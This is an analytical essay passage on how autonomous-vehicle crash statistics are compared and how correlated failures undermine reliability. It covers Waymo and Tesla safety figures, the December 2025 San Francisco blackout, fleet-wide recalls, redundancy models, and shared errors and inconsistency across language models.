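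The researchers began with the reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, took place off public roads or happened with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes. They then judged how serious each one was. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed as police-reportable, but coded a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes were police-reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymos, 64 of which were driving without anyone supervising them.

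Waymo's driverless cars had travelled about 50 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance in the same places, so Waymo's count of 64 was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgment adds further uncertainty, but even if they had counted a third more Waymo crashes, the reduction would still have been 57%.

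IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Cruise, a former rival, was involved in 50 police-reportable crashes, which could be a good or bad record depending on how far its cars drove. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

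### Why the San Francisco figures differ

The IIHS and Waymo results are close in two cities and far apart in the other two:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin result is the easiest to explain. Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024, so IIHS had a small sample, and a few more or fewer crashes could change the result completely. The San Francisco result needs more explanation. The two figures differ in at least three ways.

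One difference is that IIHS's main figure includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's covers crashes that hurt someone. Waymo does better on injuries in IIHS's data too, with 81% fewer injury crashes across the four cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found the same pattern in the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, with 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. IIHS adds that driverless cars carry expensive sensors, so a light knock is more likely to do enough damage to be reportable.

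The period is also different. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, more than IIHS had data for in all four cities combined, so much of Waymo's figure comes from later driving with newer software.

The benchmarks also differ. Waymo adjusts its human crash rate to the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive most, whereas IIHS says it matched its human drivers by place and period. Such adjustments can have a large effect. If human drivers crash twice as often on the streets Waymo uses as in the city as a whole (an invented figure), a 35% reduction against the citywide rate becomes 67.5% against the adjusted rate.

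It's unclear how much each of these contributes. Waymo's methods don't always favour Waymo, since its reductions for Phoenix and Los Angeles are slightly smaller than those from IIHS. Their results are close when they measure the same outcome over a similar distance. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo says the IIHS study supports its own analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 81% fewer. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes and its mileage by small area, so other researchers could recalculate the San Francisco figure while changing one choice at a time. For now, the 90% is good evidence about injuries but shouldn't be applied to crashes in general.

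### Which human drivers?

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal that this is part of why Waymo does better, since its cars don't get drunk or distracted. Critics want Waymo compared with someone more like a professional driver. Fortune (2026) quotes Zipper, who wrote before the IIHS study, as saying nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human".

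Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. In simulations, it compares its software with an unimpaired, attentive driver. But it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. It also says that taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be a useful comparison, but that there are no suitable public data.

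As a rough illustration, suppose sober, attentive drivers had half the average crash rate. Compared with them, Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would become 90%, and its 82% reduction in injury crashes would become 64%. The IIHS figure of 68% would become 36%. Waymo would still have lower crash rates, but its advantage in ordinary crashes would be much smaller.

Newer cars are also safer than older ones, but the age of the average car explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, comparing Waymo with all drivers and with people driving the latest generation of vehicles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than those in the newest cars. It had 88% and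 86% fewer property damage claims, respectively.

### Tesla's three baselines

The choice of baseline matters much more for Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla publishes the average distance between "major collisions", which it mostly identifies by whether an airbag or similar device deployed. The table gives its figures from early 2026, as reported by Electrek and in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026):

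| Kind of driving | Miles per major collision | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million | – |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 58% |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 84% |
| US average | 660,000 | 88% |

By July, the FSD figure had risen to 5.5 million miles, while the figure for manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, was still 2.2 million, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

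A Tesla on FSD has about eight times fewer major collisions per mile than the US average. But a Tesla that a person drives with the active safety features on has 70% fewer than the US average, so most of the improvement can't be attributed to FSD. A Tesla on FSD has about 2.4 times fewer than those manually driven cars. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, and says the US average merely reinforces the conclusion.

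There are good reasons to distrust the US average. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an analysis of Tesla's November 2025 report, points out that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. The definitions of a crash also differ. Tesla's national estimate counts vehicles in crashes after which at least one car needed towing, but a Tesla that needs towing counts only if an airbag or similar device deployed. Tesla chose the federal data behind the estimate because it most closely matched its own definition, and it acknowledges that the remaining differences could make the estimate too high or too low.

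Tesla's older cars provide a rough check on whether the US average is a fair baseline for FSD. The Teslas without active safety features date from before 2014, so they are about as old as the average American car. On non-highway roads in the 2025 report, they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the US average. Koopman suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better than average, drive in safer places or have crashes that Tesla fails to count. Any of these would make FSD look better against the US average than it is.

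### Roads, drivers and the five-second rule

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas removes the difference in the age and make of the cars, but drivers still choose when to switch FSD on. If they use it mostly on highways, where collisions are rarer per mile, it will look safer even if it is no safer than manual driving.

Suppose every Tesla has 0.2 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.8 elsewhere, whether or not FSD is on. If 64% of FSD miles are on highways but only 30% of manual miles are, FSD averages 0.42 collisions per million miles and manual driving averages 0.62. FSD appears to prevent a third of collisions without preventing any. (The 64% is real, since 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report were off the highway, but the other figures are invented.)

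Tesla has since published results for each type of road in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. In North America, FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads (which link arterial roads to local streets), and 40% fewer on local streets. The mix of road types can't explain these reductions, so they are much better evidence than the overall average.

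Drivers may still choose to use FSD on the easier miles within each type of road. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the person to drive in conditions that are hard for anyone. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and says that the results don't establish cause and effect. For FSD to have no benefit, manual miles would have to be about 1.7 times as dangerous as FSD miles on local streets and 3.2 times as dangerous on arterial roads. The gap on local streets seems possible if people take over whenever driving gets awkward. The gap on arterial roads is harder to believe, though a smaller difference in danger could still account for part of the reduction.

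Koopman also objects to how Tesla decides which crashes involve FSD. Tesla counts a crash if FSD was active within five seconds beforehand, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets a car into trouble and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count it against FSD. The crash presumably goes into the manual total instead, which makes FSD's crash rate look lower and the manual rate look higher. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. This also happens in manually driven Teslas, so it probably distorts the comparison with the US average more than the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas.

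Koopman concludes that the 2025 report provides no useful evidence about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. That was reasonable for the 2025 report, but the newer results by road type make a safety benefit more likely. But any benefit would come from the software and the supervising driver together. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates, so those rates don't show how often FSD would crash without supervision.

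A safety comparison is imprecise when it uses only a few collisions, as Tesla's European figures show. In July 2026, Tesla reported that FSD was 2.8 times as safe as manual driving on non-highway roads in five EU countries, based on six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres. Chance variation in that count alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6. On highways, Tesla reported no major collisions and called FSD 8.5 times as safe. A count of zero doesn't give a finite ratio, so the 8.5 figure must depend on some convention for handling zero counts.

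Changes in the mix of roads can mislead Tesla's critics too. In the newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year, while the distance between collisions fell. With the invented rates above, that shift would raise FSD's average collision rate by about 9% even if FSD drove as well as before on each type of road. Motorhead also reports that FSD crashes with airbag deployments rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on it. To tell whether FSD got worse, one would have to divide the number of these crashes on each type of road by the miles driven there.

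### Zero incidents

Tesla also runs robotaxis without a supervisor in the car. In July 2026, its head of AI said that these had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla also operates, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, with about a 29% chance of having none. So if "notable" means that someone was hurt, the record is compatible with driving no better than a person. "Notable" can't cover every crash, since Motorhead found three driverless crashes a month from May to July in Tesla's reports to NHTSA.

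Tesla published a stronger claim in October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, Tesla's robotaxis had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) without injuring anyone, while human drivers would have had nine injury crashes. If nine is the right expectation, drivers of average safety would drive that far without an injury crash only about once in 8,000 tries. But Motorhead's count through September includes a driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If that crash belongs in Tesla's total, the robotaxis had one injury crash where human drivers would have had nine. That would be a reduction of 89%, though with a single crash the true reduction could be as low as 38%.

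## Failures that happen together

A failure rate is an average, so a service that fails a little every day can have the same rate as one that works well for a month and then fails all over a city in one evening. For example, the dark-signal row of the robotaxi table gives 90 failures per million scenarios. If each failure is a call for help, a fleet that meets a million scenarios a month makes 90 calls.

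If the month's 90 calls were evenly spaced, one would come every eight hours. Suppose the operator always has three helpers on duty and each call takes one of them five minutes. The calls would take 450 minutes in total, about a third of one percent of the helpers' time. A manager who looked only at the monthly average would probably decide that one helper was plenty.

Now suppose the month's dark signals all occur in a single 90-minute power cut, so the calls arrive at one a minute. Three helpers can deal with 54 of them in that time, so 36 cars are still waiting at the end, and the last one will wait about an hour. The car is no worse at dark signals than before, and the monthly failure rate hasn't changed.

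Queues also grow faster than fleets. If the operator doubled the number of cars and kept three helpers, nobody would notice the shortage on an ordinary day. But when cars failed together, calls would arrive at two a minute and 126 cars would be waiting at the end, three and a half times as many as with the original fleet.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several units fail together. Anyone who concludes that a system is nearly competent because it handles 99% of cases is assuming that such failures are rare or unimportant.

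### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

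Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's utilities commission. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

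People had to fetch the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 such retrievals. (It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.) At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

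A coverage percentage for that day would look respectable. If all 63 retrievals were failed crossings and the 7,000 were the only successes, the cars handled 99.1% of the dark signals. If the same crossings had been spread over a year, a car would have been stranded about once every six days, which a city could easily tolerate.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That is plausible, since a small fleet in a small outage would rarely produce more requests than the staff could answer. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how large an outage it could have handled.

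Stalled cars can also cause further stalls. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which helpers freed them mattered. Smith suggests that this is hard to manage if a company treats each car as independent. The blocking also means that a simple queue, like the one in the invented example, probably understates the delays.

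The blackout also left human drivers stuck in the same jams as the Waymos and forced the city's rail services to cut back. But human drivers who reached a dark signal each decided for themselves when to go, while hundreds of Waymos depended on the same group of remote workers.

### One behaviour in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software can fail together. US recall reports give the estimated percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect. That percentage may be small if a factory installed a bad batch of parts, but it was 100% in three reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA within seven months.

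| Report filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop for a school bus, then drive on while its lights were still flashing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down, but not stop, for deep water on faster roads |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed |

The 100% means that any of the cars could have done this in the wrong circumstances, not that they did it every time.

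NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) confirms Missy Cummings's suspicion that a software update was to blame for the school-bus incidents. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. Waymo installed the release across most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22. Police or schools issued 12 citations before Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17. There were no collisions.

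A single flooding incident showed that Waymo's whole fleet had a problem. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive. It recalled all 3,791 of them, although only one had gone into the water, and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

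NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives dates for 13 of the construction-zone failures, and 12 of them happened on two days. Five were in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, and seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The other was in Phoenix on April 11. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and in the Bay Area they drove between the cones that closed a lane. Such clusters are to be expected with identical cars, because if one car fails at a closure, the next one to arrive will probably fail there too.

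### Failures after the fixes

Some of these failures continued after Waymo had updated the cars. On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district to reassure it that updates were in place. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district complained of five school-bus violations since then. Waymo didn't finish installing the updates until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it called the fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools.

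Later incidents need a different explanation. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes the exchange. The car had stopped correctly and drove on only after the wrong answer, so the November fix may have worked as intended and still not prevented the violation.

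The radio station Talk1370 reported that another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on March 25. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Schools are closed for much of the summer, but several months of term without a citation suggest that the problem has at least become rarer.

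The construction-zone fix did worse. Every driverless car had it by June 29, yet Waymo's cars were in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (state notice, quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

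These recalls are consistent with Waymo's low crash rates, but they show that its cars' mistakes are less independent than those of the same number of human drivers, which affects how much can go wrong in a single day.

### Why adding a backup helps less than it seems

Engineers often protect against failure with redundancy, using two or more components, called channels, that can each do the job alone. If each of two channels fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), so adding the second channel raises reliability from 99% to 99.99%.

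The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, corrects this calculation. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all the channels at once, such as a fire or a loss of power. If p is the probability that one channel fails,

probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the shared causes contribute 0.1% and the independent failures only 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the figure for independent channels. More channels barely help:

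| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

Even if only 1% of failures share a cause, two channels fail together about twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. Once a system has two channels, it's usually better to work on the shared cause, for example by giving each channel its own power supply, than to add a third channel.

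Shared causes also make a clean record weaker evidence. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1% after 3,000 trials without a failure, but it assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials come in batches of 100 that share the same street, weather and hour, and that results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent trials. Similarly, 7,000 crossings on one evening are good evidence about dark signals but count as only one trial of a large blackout.

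### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Separate power supplies don't help if both channels run software with the same bug. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to solve this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Its benefits depend heavily on whether teams who never talk to each other make independent mistakes.

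Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

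Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

Voting would still have been worthwhile. The average version failed on about 700 inputs per million. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a random set of three of the 27 versions would have had at least two wrong on about 37 inputs per million, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one per million. The programs were small and written by students, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other software, but there's no obvious reason why professionals working from a shared specification would avoid failing on the same inputs.

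Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the programmers, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. For two versions written independently and an input chosen at random,

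probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is never negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Suppose no version fails on 98% of inputs, and each version has a 50% chance of failing on each of the other 2%. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent.

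Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that different inputs may be hard for each. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. For example, a camera that is less reliable in glare and a radar that is less reliable among metal barriers might fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided that glare doesn't affect the radar and barriers don't affect the camera. Two channels are therefore most useful together when different inputs are hard for each, and least useful when they are copies of the same program, like the thousands of copies in a robotaxi fleet.

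### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers who want more reliable answers from language models sometimes ask several models and take the majority answer. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Suppose three models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and a majority vote decides the final answer. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 97.2% of the time. If the models always err on the same questions, it is right 90% of the time, and the other two models add nothing. If half of each model's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the vote is right about 94% of the time. If exactly two models make every error together, they outvote the third on 15% of questions, and accuracy drops to 85%, which is worse than using any one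 of the models alone.

Each of the three models scores 90% in all of these cases, so a developer can't tell from benchmark scores which case applies. The developer needs to know which questions each model got wrong and what it answered.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong. They studied 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on another leaderboard, HELM. On one of the leaderboards, the average rate of agreement was 60%. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time.

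Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture or a similar size, agreed more often. One pair on HELM gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because Meta had built one from the other. But more accurate models also had more highly correlated errors, even across developers, so the problem may not go away as models improve. This correlation may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong have the most tempting wrong answers.

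In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to account for wrong answers that many models tend to give. They gave 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. In their examples from GPQA-Diamond, this share ranged from about 2% for one pair to 47% for another. They then calculated the share expected by chance, given how often each model in the pair was wrong and how strongly the other 36 models converged on particular wrong answers.

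Their corrected score is 0 if a pair shares wrong answers only as often as chance predicts and 1 if it does so as often as possible. To find out which pairs score lowest, Tieman and Markou collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' replies together. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they corrected this measure for how often each character appears, the average score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar ones. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning instead gave almost equal averages (0.141 against 0.139).

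So choosing models that write differently might roughly halve the excess of shared errors. The relationship is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, though it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a vote among dissimilar models is more accurate. They also calculated the shared errors expected by chance as if all questions were equally hard, so part of the excess is probably the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

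*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote explain little of that gap, because 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

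At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study treats as knowledge that the group has but can't use. That slightly overstates what the models know, because with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some right answers will be lucky guesses. A seller could still truthfully advertise that its set of models "covers" 98.4% of Colombian law questions, while a customer who couldn't tell which model to believe would get right answers to 84.3%.

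The same arithmetic applies when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of documents and a second model reviewing them overlooks 10% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of documents still contain a mistake after the review. If the reviewer shares the misconceptions behind half of the mistakes and so overlooks them all, at least 5% of documents still contain one.

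Correlated errors also concentrate failures on the same people. The study by Kim and colleagues included 20 models that rated résumés. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten will almost certainly get through somewhere. If all ten use the same model in the same way, one good applicant in ten is rejected everywhere. In either case, each employer would accurately report that its software handles 90% of good applicants correctly.

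### Fixing every car at once

The operator can fix a shared fault everywhere, which is a great advantage. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin on the same morning as the Waymo, and no software update will change how they drive. Faults also show up sooner in a large fleet. A fault that occurs once every million miles would appear about four times a week in Waymo's fleet, while a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it once a century.

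The best example is the flooded road, where one empty car drove into water and Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day. If 3,791 human drivers had the same bad habit, most would keep it until they had a scare themselves.

This advantage is worth more when the repair is fast compared with the damage. The last car was updated 56 days after the first known school-bus incident, which was fast enough to keep the number of citations small. In the blackout, service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged, but that was still too late for the ambulance. No company can write, test and install an update during an emergency that lasts one evening, so it has to prepare in advance for sudden common causes of failure.

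The repair also has to work, and the construction-zone fix evidently didn't work well enough. Updating every car at once can also cause failures across the fleet, since a routine update introduced the school-bus fault. Companies can limit this risk by installing new software on a few cars first. If an update would cause 100 failures a week across the fleet, trying it on 5% of the cars would cause about five, though a good fix would then take longer to reach the other 95%.

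A developer can correct only its own language models. If models from several companies share a misconception, each company has to find and correct it separately, and until they all have, a vote among the models may keep producing the wrong answer.

Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as without power. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told San Francisco's supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That should prevent the queue, which was the main problem in December, but it also removes a human check from every dark signal in the region at once. If the software misjudges a type of intersection, every car that reaches one could make the same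 mistake.

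## Repeated use and long tasks

Suppose two programs answer refund requests, and both score 90% on a test of 100 different requests. The first always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong. The second has a 90% chance of getting any request right each time it tries. Despite their similar scores, they will behave very differently when people use them repeatedly.

Consistency means being right every time on the same task, or on rewordings of it, instead of only on average. To measure it, researchers give a system each task k times and report how often it succeeds on all k tries. Many also report how often it succeeds on at least one. If the system has probability p of solving a task and the tries are independent,

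success on at least one of k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success on all k tries = pᵏ

The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. With eight tries, the two programs look like this:

| Program | One try | At least one of eight tries | All eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |

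The second program is better if someone can easily check each answer, because another try will nearly always fix a failure. Even without checking, the majority answer from three tries would be right 97.2% of the time, as with three independent models. The first program gains nothing from repetition, but its owner can learn which ten requests not to give it. If nobody checks the answers, a customer who makes the same request eight times has a 57% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from the second program.

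Real systems fall somewhere between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Accessibility profiles

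Users rarely repeat a request word for word. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how well more than 20 models answer the same question in different wordings. It defines a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A language model wrote the rewordings, and other models checked that the meaning hadn't changed. People agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of a sample.

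A model's accessibility profile shows how these shares are spread over a benchmark's questions. The researchers draw it as a curve:

R(τ) = share of questions with an accessibility of at least τ

The left end of the curve shows the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording. The right end, where τ is 1, shows the share it answers correctly in every wording tested, called the reliable share. The area under the curve equals the average score over all questions and wordings. If new wordings affected the two refund programs the same way new tries do, the area under both curves would be 0.9. The first curve would be flat at 90%, while the second would stay at 100% up to τ = 0.9 and then drop to zero.

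Four models scored within 2.8 points of each other on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. They could answer nearly the same share of questions in at least one wording, but the shares they answered reliably across wordings differed by up to 11.1 points. A buyer who chose among them by accuracy would treat them as nearly equal, even though one would fail noticeably more often when users phrased questions their own way.

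In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores, the model more likely to get at least one of five wordings right was less likely to get all five right. This is partly arithmetic. With two tries, the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding both times always add up to twice the average score, so if two models have the same average, the one with the higher rate on one measure has the lower rate on the other. The size of the reversal is more informative, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 of the pairs. Accuracy ranks models in much the same order as the reliable share when the models are far apart, and is a poor guide mainly when they are close. In 24% of the pairs within three points of each other on accuracy, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share.

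An average can stay the same while many individual results change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that rewording questions typically moved accuracy by no more than five points but changed the results on up to 23% of questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 got 52.3% right in the original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took its most common result across wordings, yet the two results differed on 16.5% of questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which users may not mind, but the rest must have almost cancelled out.

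### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated tries with changes to the question. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 86%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. All five models succeeded at least once on every family, so they had the ability but didn't always use it successfully.

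The drop from about 97% to 86% is large, but it would be larger if errors were spread evenly. Four tries at each of four prompts make 16 answers, and a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models' errors therefore seem concentrated in certain families, which makes these models more like the first refund program than the second. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, so a user who avoided pictures could avoid many of the errors.

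An original question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found such a failure absurd. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how models handle easy questions in general, and users who ask ordinary easy questions should see fewer failures than these figures suggest.

### Agents given the same task five times

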